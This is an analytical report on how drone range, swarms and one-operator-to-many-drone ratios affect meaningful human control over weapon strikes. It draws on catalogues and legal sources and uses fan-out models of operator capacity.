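# Weapon range, drone swarms and the one-operator-to-many-drones ratio: what they do to human control of weapons

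## The decisions in a drone strike and the terms used to describe human control

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or is itself the weapon. Each Reaper, the best-known early type, has its own crew on the ground, who fly it over a satellite link, watch its video and release its missiles by command. That was still a fair picture of armed drones in general in 2015. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) described drones as remotely piloted aircraft with relatively little automation and with a person in control of any use of weapons.

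That arrangement has since loosened, because armed drones now fly further and armed forces increasingly ask one person to supervise several of them. Many newer drones are also expendable. A one-way attack drone destroys itself in its strike, and a loitering munition is an expendable drone that can circle and wait or search before it strikes. Somebody still launches every drone. The dispute is about which of the later decisions people still make, and how much they know about the target when they make them.

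### The decisions in one strike

In a strike with one drone, one pilot and one target, such as a truck on a road behind a front line, a commander or the pilot decides to launch the drone and then where to search. The pilot notices something on the video feed and then has to identify it, which is harder. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) gives the example of people loading rakes onto a truck, who can look like people loading rifles. (Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons.) The pilot or a superior then approves the strike. The pilot steers the weapon to the truck, can abort if a bus pulls up alongside, and afterwards assesses the result to help decide whether to strike again.

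"The pilot" is shorthand for several people. In *Increasing complexity*, a 2023 report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch point out that intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators each make some of the decisions in a drone strike.

The law of armed conflict constrains the middle of the sequence most, through three rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose their means carefully, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

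Distance and number disturb different parts of the sequence:

| Decision | One drone, one pilot, working link | The drone flies beyond its link | One person has many drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A person decides for this drone | The same, but this may be the last human act | One order may release the whole group |
| Search area | The pilot adjusts it in flight | A person fixes it before launch | A person sets it for the group; software may divide it up |
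| Finding | The pilot watches the video | People do it before launch, or onboard software does it in flight | Software flags candidates |
| Identifying | The pilot studies the object | People do it before launch, or software matches a stored profile | The person checks what software suggests, if time allows |
| Approving | A person approves this target | A person approves a target, or a class of targets, before launch | A person approves targets in a queue, or approves the mission once |
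| Steering | The pilot steers | Software steers | Software steers |
| Aborting | The pilot can abort until shortly before impact | Nobody can; only limits loaded before launch remain | The person can, if they notice the reason in time |
| Assessing the result | The pilot looks, if a camera survives | People find out later by other means | People review some strikes, often later |

### Range and the control link

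Range is how far a weapon can fly from its launch point. Control-link range is how far away a person can be and still see through the weapon's sensors and send it commands. The Reaper's satellite link reaches about as far as the aircraft can fly, so distance alone does not prevent a crew on another continent from watching the target and breaking off the attack.

An operator can no longer direct a drone once it flies beyond the range of its link or the link fails, which can happen close to the launch point. Michael Carey writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion post on the war in Ukraine, that jamming routinely cuts operators' links inside a belt that various estimates put at 15 to 25 kilometres deep. Drones there rely on terminal guidance, software that steers to the target in the last part of the flight without the operator. The operator's involvement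 often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone on a fibre-optic cable keeps its link under the same jamming. An operator may therefore lose control of a short-range drone in conditions where a longer-range one can still be controlled.

When a drone will fly beyond the range of its communications link, people can still find, identify and approve a fixed target, such as a radar station, before launch. The drone then flies to the target's coordinates. People still make every decision up to approval, but by the time the drone arrives, those decisions are older by the length of the flight. If the target moves, or nobody knows where it is, software has to find it by comparing sensor readings with a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle.

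In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Software that only navigates, or that locks on to a target people have already defined, does not meet the definition. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off the strike. On the ICRC's reading, the user must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

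Autonomous weapons in this sense are not new. According to Kayser and Pletsch, the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drew far fewer objections because they operate in a fixed position next to their users and fire at simple shapes in the sky. A drone that travels is neither in a fixed position nor next to its users, who may no longer know exactly where or when it will attack.

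### One person, several drones

With ten drones in clear radio contact, an operator can in principle look through every camera and stop every strike, but the operator's attention is limited. Software takes over the steering first, because one person can't fly ten aircraft by hand, and then usually the searching. The operator then identifies targets by checking what the software has flagged. If each of the ten drones flags a vehicle within the same minute, the operator has an average of six seconds to check each one. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the largest number of uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, and have tried to estimate it. The operator can keep approving targets one at a time or switch to mission-level authorisation, which means approving an area, a time window and a class of targets, but not each target.

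Multi-drone control means that one person directs several drones, whether or not the drones coordinate with each other. A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide tasks among themselves, and a team may supervise it. Directing four unconnected drones strains the operator's attention. A swarm also makes it harder to predict which drone will go where, because software determines this during the flight.

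The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from the drones' interaction and that nobody specified for any single drone. Users could then predict the swarm's performance only in terms of probability. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon. It concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful in all circumstances. That conclusion probably does not apply to simpler swarms, such as a group that only keeps its spacing and divides up the ground to search, because their behaviour is much easier to predict.

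The operator ratio is the number of drones per person controlling them. The ratio for a single drone team can vary widely depending on whether planners, navigators and support crew are included, so anyone citing a ratio should state who is counted.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly describes the human role in terms of "the loop", a loose metaphor for the cycle of decisions that ends in a strike. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) supplied definitions that others still cite. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon does both under the oversight of someone who can override it, and out of the loop if it does both without any human input or interaction. Researchers who study operators use a similar pair of terms. In management by consent, the machine proposes an action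 and takes it only after a person approves. In management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

People can label the same weapon differently, depending on which decisions they count as part of the loop. The AMRAAM, a missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft, works out its own course to the target. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) observes that the human is out of the loop if the loop is the choice of course, but in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to release the missile. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law article by a US Army lawyer, collects harder cases. A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft by "calling plays", as a former US Air Force secretary put it, might seem to be on the loop. A former NATO secretary general considers a human out of the loop if they give only the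 initial order. Another author holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. One US Air Force officer argued that all three labels could apply to a single imaginary drone swarm.

Even where everyone agrees on the label, it sets no minimum standard for the quality of human control. DiNapoli remarks that the label applies whether the person is awake or asleep at the switch. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system used against incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do so that some writers say no human is really in the loop.

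Sharkey's scale shows how much a single label can hide. It has five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

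Levels 1, 2 and 3 all count as "in the loop" under the 2012 definition, since nothing happens without a human command. Sharkey calls level 1 ideal, level 2 acceptable only if the person really deliberates, and level 3 unacceptable. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and cites one experiment on an interface for supervising missiles in flight, in which operators became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. One experiment is weak evidence for rejecting level 3 in every case, but it is enough to show that an operator can approve a recommendation without judging whether it is right.

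Reports from Ukraine describe human control in contradictory terms, even though the conditions they report are similar. The Lieber Institute post calls the requirement for human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. Yet both describe operators who face more targets than they can properly review. The Cipher Brief mentions Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from video, or about one every 50 seconds. People still validate those targets, and the work may fall to a large staff, so the figure alone does not prove that they approve targets without checking them. But knowing that a human validates each target does not establish how carefully it is reviewed.

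DiNapoli also objects that the idea of a loop leaves out people who acted earlier. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. The same applies to drones, because greater distance and larger numbers both mean that planners and programmers make more of the decisions in advance.

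Writers disagree most about how much those earlier decisions can make up for a lack of human control at the point of use. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. The Lieber Institute post proposes that commanders load boundaries and expiry times before launch, since a map and a clock still work under jamming. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the opposite view, that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control at the point of use. This objection is partly right, because boundaries limit where a drone may strike but cannot account for a bus that enters the area after launch.

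### Meaningful human control

The main alternative to the "loop" terms is "meaningful human control". The term comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, responded to British policy. The government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and had said this could be entirely legal.

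Article 36 answered that someone always sets some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. For each individual attack, it asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. The group wrote that control stops being meaningful when an autonomous weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration.

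Later lists of conditions vary. Article 36 (2016) added reliable technology, timely human judgement and the potential for timely intervention. Sharkey wants full awareness of the situation, sufficient time to deliberate and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Kayser and Pletsch want users who understand the weapon and its surroundings and can limit its area, duration and targets. They say less about time to deliberate, and may accept limits set beforehand where Sharkey insists on a means of aborting. Most accounts share three conditions: enough information about the target, enough time to consider it, and the power to intervene. Several lists also include accountability, but it applies afterwards, and it is hard to fairly blame someone who lacked the other three.

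Critics find the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 concedes that it needs further definition, but replies that "appropriate" or "effective" would leave the same question open. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the more useful criticism that people use the phrase without saying whether the control is over the weapon system, its critical functions, or individual attacks. The choice determines whether one person can be said to control many drones. An operator who can recall a whole swarm controls the system, but may know nothing about any single strike.

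Philosophers have built fuller theories of such control, treaty articles impose specific duties, and states have their own definitions. The advantage of the three conditions is that one can check them against a particular strike by asking how old the operator's picture of the target was at impact, how many seconds of attention the operator gave that target, and until what moment an order to stop could still have reached the weapon.

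In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked at what point human control over a weapons system ceases to be meaningful. This can be tested by finding which combinations of range, number of drones and connection leave an operator without enough information, enough time or the power to intervene in an individual strike. The definitions already suggest some answers. An operator flying one drone over a fibre-optic cable can have all three. If one drone is sent to a radar station beyond the range of its link, the operator has ample time to think before launch, but the information ages during the flight and no order to stop can reach the drone. With ten nearby drones and good links, the operator still has the information and can order a stop, but runs out of time to consider each strike. With ten drones beyond the range of their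 links, control depends entirely on what people decided before launch.

In practice, operators could have more or less control than these expectations suggest. Good software may give an operator a clearer picture than a shaky video feed would. An operator with only one drone and a perfect link may still approve whatever the software recommends.

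## What weapon catalogues show about range, and what distance does to a strike decision

Readers can use two public lists from spring 2023 to check whether armed drones fly further than they used to. Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists each weapon's weight, range, endurance (how long it can stay in the air) and top speed, and the year its maker unveiled it. It cites sources such as makers' websites and the defence trade press, and includes abandoned prototypes from the 1970s as well as weapons now in use. *Small drones, big problem*, a summary by Drone Wars, a British group that monitors military drones, puts the total at over 200.

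Drone Wars also traces these weapons to the mid-1970s, when the Pentagon planned "harassment drones" that would search a pre-programmed area by themselves, circling until a radar there began to transmit and then diving on it. Small weapons that infantry can carry followed in the 2000s, beginning with the American Switchblade. Iran developed a separate line of cheap drones for long-range strikes.

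The other list covers fewer weapons in more depth. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, describe 24 loitering munitions from makers in ten states, and record what each weapon does by itself and what its operator still has to do. They wanted to include established makers (eight of the weapons are Israeli and four American), makers in newer producer states such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had been used in combat. They preferred material from makers and defence ministries to press reports, and noted where information was missing. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, one of the best-known long-range drones, partly because they had too little information about its automation and partly because it may not count as a loitering munition.

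In a companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found that all 24 weapons appear to have some automated navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop. A majority reportedly have a "wave-off", which lets the operator call off a strike if, say, a civilian appears. At least eight seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that human approval of each target is still a widely accepted principle, but that these weapons appear to have a "latent capability" to strike without it.

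The loop labels are inconsistent here too. In one table, Bode and Watts place a person who approves targets found by software "on the loop", but their summary describes the same arrangement as "in the loop". A count of weapons with a human in the loop could change considerably depending on which usage it follows.

Other surveys are broader. Bode and Watts mention a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that mapped autonomy in 381 systems in 2017, and one by Heather Roff that coded 18 "autonomous" capabilities across 284 weapons. Daan Kayser's 2021 survey for PAX is more relevant to distance. It covered ten weapons, four of them loitering munitions, and Kayser saw a trend towards longer operating times, larger operating areas and a wider choice of targets. Four weapons are too few to establish a worldwide trend, but Gettinger's list is long enough to test the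 trend in distance.

### Whether range has grown

Gettinger sorts most of his weapons into three weight groups. Judging from the rows, "Micro" means up to about 2 kg, "Mini" about 2 to 15 kg and "Small", despite the name, anything heavier, up to about 200 kg. These are the longest ranges he lists in each group, in kilometres, by the year of unveiling:

| Weight group | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 | 2020 to May 2023 |
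|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | no weapons listed | 32 | 20 | 15 |
| Mini | no weapons listed | 200 | 440 | 100 |
| Small | 603 | 200 | 1,100 | at least 750 |

Within each group, range does not rise steadily from left to right. The 603 km figure comes from an American design of 1981, and most of the heavy weapons unveiled since 2020 have a shorter range. Endurance has barely increased either. Boeing's Pave Tiger of 1983 could fly for eight hours, Israel's Harpy of 1986 for nine, and an Estonian weapon from 2019 for ten.

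Maximum range is a crude measure because a single unusual weapon can determine it. The 1,100 km figure is for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, and the next-longest range among heavy weapons of that decade is 288 km. Iran's Kian, listed at 1,000 km in 2014, isn't in the table because it has no weight group.

Comparing successive versions of one weapon avoids some of this. Gettinger lists a range of 150 km for the original Harpy and 200 km for the Harpy NG of 2016. But Watts and Bode list 200 km for the original too, which would mean that the range did not increase in thirty years of development. The Switchblade's range rose from 10 km in 2012 to 80 km in 2020, but the later model weighs six times as much.

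The mix of weapons did change. All fifteen weapons unveiled before 2000 are in the heaviest group. Weapons in the lighter groups first appear in 2006, and most of the Mini weapons have ranges of 5 to 60 km, so the typical one-way attack drone of 2023 probably had a shorter range than its predecessors of the 1980s. A few makers also added weapons that fly about 1,000 km. Bode and Watts cite Gettinger's estimate that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Both lists stop little more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they don't show what has happened since.

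A munition's listed range can also understate its reach. Bode and Watts report that the American company Kratos launched a Switchblade from an uncrewed aircraft and claimed that this extended the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude". The extra range came from the aircraft carrying the munition closer to the target, not from any improvement to the munition itself.

### What the word "range" measures

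Basic figures differ from list to list. Gettinger gives Fire Shadow, a cancelled British weapon, a range of 100 km, while Watts and Bode give it 150 km. The original Harpy weighs 144 kg in Gettinger's database, 114 kg in Watts and Bode's catalogue and 130 kg in their report. Such differences are probably normal for figures taken from brochures and press reports, and they are one more reason not to read much into a 50 km gain in range.

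A more serious problem is that a listed range may not be how far the weapon can fly. The catalogue gives the Harpy a "range" of 200 km, but in the companion report Bode and Watts describe the same 200 km as its communication range. The second description fits much better, because a weapon that flies for nine hours at 180 km/h covers 1,620 km. Gettinger also lists the same 40 km range for four weapons made by the Israeli company UVision, although the lightest weighs 3 kg and flies for half an hour, while the heaviest weighs 25 kg and flies for an hour. The most likely explanation is that they use the same radio link.

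A brochure may describe either a longer flight distance or a longer control-link distance as longer range, but the two have opposite effects on human control. If a maker doubles the distance a drone can fly without extending the link, the operator loses sight of it for more of the flight, whereas doubling the link's range lets the operator watch and call off strikes further away.

### What distance does to information, area and the link

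Suppose a drone flies in a straight line at 180 km/h, close to the 185 km/h that Gettinger lists for the Shahed-136. For each distance, the table shows the flight time, the area of a circle with that radius, and how far a person could walk at 5 km/h during the flight.

| Distance to target | Flight time | Area within reach | Distance a person could walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 3 min 20 s | 314 km² | 280 m |
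| 40 km | 13 min | 5,000 km² | 1.1 km |
| 100 km | 33 min | 31,400 km² | 2.8 km |
| 200 km | 1 h 7 min | 126,000 km² | 5.6 km |
| 1,000 km | 5 h 33 min | 3.14 million km² | 28 km |

If people approve a target when a drone launches and learn nothing more about it, their information is five and a half hours old by the time the drone arrives from 1,000 km away. A nearby street that was empty at four in the morning may be full of people by half past nine.

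The time between the decision to launch a weapon and its strike depends on how long the weapon waits as well as how far it flies. A drone flying at 600 km/h, the top speed Gettinger lists for the Chien Hsiang, would cover 1,000 km in an hour and forty minutes. A weapon with the Harpy's nine hours of endurance reaches a point 200 km away in little over an hour and can then circle for nearly eight. If it strikes at the end of that time, the decision to launch it is older than it would be after the direct 1,000 km flight. For a weapon that loiters, endurance is therefore a better guide than range to how outdated the information behind the launch could become.

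The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so a drone that flies ten times as far can reach a hundred times as much ground. A drone with a range of 1,000 km can reach an area nearly as large as India. A strike is physically possible anywhere in that area, but a drone sent to one address searches none of it, and a drone sent to search uses up flying time getting there. At 180 km/h, a drone with nine hours of endurance has nearly eight hours to search an area 200 km away and about three and a half to search one 1,000 km away.

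Distance weakens the radio link between operator and drone because the signal spreads out, and the Earth's curve eventually blocks it. A drone flying at 100 metres drops below the horizon of an antenna on the ground after roughly 40 km. At about 4,500 metres, the ceiling listed for the Harpy, it stays above the horizon for more than 200 km. Beyond the horizon, the signal needs a relay, such as another aircraft, a satellite or a chain of masts. Jamming, as in Ukraine, can break the link at much shorter distances.

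### Flying to fixed coordinates

How much these effects weaken control depends on how the drone finds its target. People might choose a fuel depot 1,000 km away and load its coordinates into the drone, which is how Drone Wars describes the Shahed drones working. These drones steer by satellite navigation and by measuring their own movements, without an operator guiding them to the target.

The 3.14 million km² area hardly matters here, because the drone is heading for one point, though a navigation error could still bring it down somewhere else. Losing the link doesn't change the target. Nearly all the loss of control comes from the age of the information. Five and a half hours make little difference to the depot, but a family may have stopped next to it since launch, and without a working link nobody can turn the drone away to spare them.

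A long flight matters more when the target can move. A runway will still be there when the drone arrives, but a missile launcher that was parked when the drone took off could be 330 km away if it drives at 60 km/h, and the drone will hit the place where it stood. Bode and Watts cite analysts who say that the Shahed-136 can't strike moving targets, but they add that it can possibly receive new coordinates in flight. That would give people some power to intervene, but to use it well they would need a fresh view of the target from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone.

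### Searching by sensor

Without coordinates, the drone needs an area to search and a target profile to match. The Harpy is the standard example. As Bode and Watts describe it, the person launching it decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and the weapon's software selects the particular radar. The software looks for signals in frequency bands that people specified beforehand.

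The age of the information, the size of the area and the loss of the link all matter at once. To make the advance judgement that the ICRC expects, the user has to know the whole search area for as long as the weapon is active. Widening the search radius from 5 km to 50 km multiplies the area by 100, and extending the search from half an hour to nine hours multiplies the time by 18. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of the change: the user has to answer for 1,800 times as much. No planning staff can increase its knowledge on that scale, so at some point the user is relying on the target profile alone.

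At any distance, a weapon with a narrow target profile is less likely to mistake a civilian object for a target. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas many civilian lorries look like military ones. The Harpy also has a useful safeguard that works without a link to an operator. If the radar it is attacking switches off, it breaks off the attack and goes back to circling. But this safeguard responds only to the radar, so it would not stop an attack because people were walking past.

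A link to the operator at the end of the search can let a person decide whether to attack the target it finds. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has both a radio seeker and a camera. According to Watts and Bode, when the seeker detects a radar, it can direct the camera there so that the operator can look and approve the attack. The makers say the weapon can also operate autonomously. Two attacks at the same distance, after the same search, can therefore differ in whether a person makes a decision about the particular radar.

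### Piloting the drone all the way

A person can also direct the drone throughout. The Harop, from the same maker as the Harpy, flies itself to a holding area and waits. The operator can move it elsewhere, study a target on video, order the attack and still call it off and try again. Bode and Watts count these as four points at which a person can exercise control. As long as the link works, the operator's information is as fresh at 200 km as at 2 km, and the size of the reachable area doesn't matter, because a person selects the target within it.

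Even very long links add little delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km high, and back down. The operator sees the picture a quarter of a second late, and a command to abort takes another quarter of a second to reach the drone. In that half second, a drone flying at 185 km/h moves about 25 metres. The delay is too long to react to someone who steps out just before impact, but it is trivial next to five and a half hours. Satellites in lower orbits shorten it.

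The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the link. A relay aircraft can fail or come under attack. A mobile network reaches only where there are masts, and whoever runs it can switch it off. Human control then depends on what the drone does when it loses the signal. If it turns back or ditches, the operator's last decision stands. If it continues to a target the operator had already chosen, the case is like the fuel depot, except that the information may be only seconds old. If it starts to search by itself, a piloted weapon has become an autonomous one in mid-flight, possibly over ground that nobody assessed for autonomous search.

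Distance can help the operator. Bode and Watts worry that soldiers who launch small munitions close to the front may be less able to question a target that software suggests, because they are in danger and short of time. A crew far from the fighting, with a lawyer in the room and a steady picture, should find it easier to question the software. Range weakens control when it forces people to decide before the flight or leaves the decision to software at the end of it. A longer-range weapon need not do either if its data link covers the full distance.

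### Does longer range make force less predictable?

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions make it less predictable where, when and against whom an army uses force. They start by dividing human control into the technology itself, the situation (where and for how long people use the weapon) and decision-making (how people supervise it). This scheme comes from 2020 publications by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and, separately, by SIPRI with the ICRC.

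Their argument links the last two. Soldiers may send a loitering munition to search a broad area for a target instead of firing it at a known one. As the area and the time in the air grow, it gets harder to predict where and when the munition will strike. Legal judgements about an attack depend on the circumstances at a particular time and place, so a commander who can't foresee those circumstances is poorly placed to make such judgements.

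The question of "against whom" arises because makers have widened the range of targets. The early weapons targeted radars, but 14 of the 24 in the catalogue can carry warheads intended for use against people, and makers advertise several for use in cities, where sensor data is harder to interpret. Bode and Watts also refer to "wide area effects", a phrase usually used for large explosions. They mean that even a small warhead threatens a wide area if nobody knows where in that area it will land.

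To link area to control, Bode and Watts quote Article 36, which wrote that greater area and longer duration "of independent operation" reduce predictability and so reduce control. The word "independent" fits the Harpy, but it doesn't obviously fit the Harop, or any weapon whose operator watches the target and approves the strike. Yet in discussing Ukraine, Bode and Watts suggest that the ranges of weapons such as the Lancet-3 and the Switchblade, mostly 10 to 40 km, may make force more unpredictable, even though an operator appears to approve each strike. A strike at 40 km may well be unpredictable to the people underneath it, but not to an operator who has just chosen the target on a screen.

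The best reply to Bode and Watts is that time in the air can improve control. They report this argument themselves, from earlier work by Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel. Loitering gives soldiers longer to decide when and what to strike, and may let them tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. A mortar crew can't stop a round in flight. Bode and Watts answer that, compared with those weapons, loitering munitions involve more general decisions about targets and leave the exact place of the strike uncertain.

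The two sides seem to have different missions in mind. The reply is right about a weapon that somebody is watching, because an extra twenty minutes over the target gives that person more time to notice the bus. But the answer is right about a weapon left to search, because the extra time gives something unforeseen more chance to match the profile. Nobody can tell from a weapon's range and endurance which of these missions it will be used for.

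Users can also restrict where a long-range weapon strikes. A weapon that flies 1,000 km but is allowed to strike only inside a square 2 km on a side has 4 km² to search, far less than the 314 km² open to a 10 km weapon that is allowed to strike anywhere within reach. But a short range limits the area even if nobody sets a limit. With a long-range weapon, people have to set the limit themselves, and they can make it too wide or otherwise get it wrong. This seems to be the strongest version of the worry about range, and it holds even though users can restrict the weapon.

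Bode and Watts also claim that decades of building and using such weapons have made a lower standard of control seem acceptable, without open debate. A catalogue is a weak test of this claim. Makers who still advertise human approval presumably think that their customers or the public expect it, but armies may no longer keep to that standard.

### What a specification sheet leaves out

A specification sheet is partly sales material. Makers may play up autonomy to buyers and play it down to international bodies, according to evidence to a British parliamentary committee that Bode and Watts quote. The maker of Turkey's Kargu-2 promoted it in 2018 as able to "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone entered the target's coordinates. After a United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya might have used it without human supervision, the maker described its strikes as fully under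 the operator's control. Outsiders can't tell from the brochures whether the maker changed the weapon or only the description.

The word "autonomous" doesn't reliably show that a weapon chooses its own targets. Michael Horowitz has pointed out that companies often use it for flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. A count of every "autonomous" weapon in the lists would therefore include many whose targets are chosen by people. Readers who trust the phrase "human in the loop" could also overestimate human control, because the person may barely make the choice. Bode and Watts ask states to publish more about how they train operators, which would at least show whether anyone teaches them to question the software.

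The largest gap in the catalogues concerns the orders under which soldiers use a weapon. Two armies can buy the same drone, and one may require an officer to approve every strike on live video while the other loads a search area and a target profile and waits. Watts and Bode say they do not know whether anyone has used the automated features they list. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any army has fielded even the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although it has existed since the 1980s and writers routinely cite it as an autonomous weapon.

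## Models of how many drones one person can supervise

Even with a working link to one drone, an operator may have several others to watch. Estimates of how many one person can handle go back to research on ground robots in the early 2000s. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), by Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed fan-out as one measure of how far a robot stretches its user's attention. Fan-out is calculated from two quantities that researchers who study armed drones still use.

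### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. If a simple robot drives in a straight line and stops at the first tree, its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the tree. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get the vehicle working properly again, including the time spent understanding the problem and entering commands.

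A drone that manages alone for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of attention takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of its operator's time. Dividing the operator's whole time by that fraction gives the number of drones that fit into it:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, each drone takes up one-eleventh of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 11. The operator attends to one drone while the other ten fly on their own. If a person has to steer continuously, as when driving a car, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

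Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on simulated search robots and found neglect time surprisingly hard to measure. They first left a robot alone and timed how long it kept making progress. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave short, safe instructions to robots they didn't trust. So they had to use the time a robot stayed active between commands instead. A demonstration of how long a drone can fly unattended will therefore probably overstate how many drones a careful operator would take on.

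Interaction time isn't constant either. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking all the robots to see which needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and so does remembering if their situations are very different. In the example above, if this raises the interaction time from 60 to 90 seconds, fan-out falls from 11 to about 7.7. An estimate from a trial with two or three drones is therefore a poor guide to how an operator would cope with eleven.

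### Waiting time

The basic formula assumes that a drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption by adding waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Some of the waiting comes from queues, since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention. If drones in the example wait one minute on average, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

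Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment with twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees and none with operational drone experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, in one half-hour session with seven changes of plan and another with thirteen. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators dealt with the changes. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, management by exception, the software armed and fired weapons at targets in the mission plan unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

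Under the heavier workload, including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for management by exception, where one might have expected almost no waiting. A fan-out of 11 would fall to about 7 drones with a 36% reduction and to between 3 and 4 with a 67% reduction.

Most of the waiting came from lost awareness, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness only when an aircraft needed help and the operator wasn't busy with another task, so reducing the operator's workload would not necessarily have removed this delay. One version of the software, which predicted busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule strikes, seems to have made the delay worse because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

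The corrected formula is best read as a rough penalty for waiting. While a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, so the wait uses none of the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell count it anyway because the waiting drone is performing badly, and they present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. Waiting also depends on the number of drones. They measured it with four aircraft, and an operator with eleven would presumably face longer queues and have more to lose track of. With three people per version, the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is much more certain that the basic formula is too optimistic.

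### Time to approve a target

Fan-out covers every kind of attention a drone might need, but the time a person spends deciding whether to approve a target matters most for human control of weapons. A simple calculation can isolate that time using utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%.

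Suppose that each drone flags one possible target every ten minutes, and that the operator does nothing except decide on those targets. At 70% utilisation, the operator has 420 seconds for decisions in each ten-minute period. If a decision takes 45 seconds, that is enough for 9 drones. If it takes two minutes, it is enough for 3. The same calculation in reverse gives the time available for each target:

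| Drones | Targets in ten minutes | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 min 45 s |
| 10 | 10 | 42 s |
| 20 | 20 | 21 s |
| 50 | 50 | 8.4 s |
| 100 | 100 | 4.2 s |

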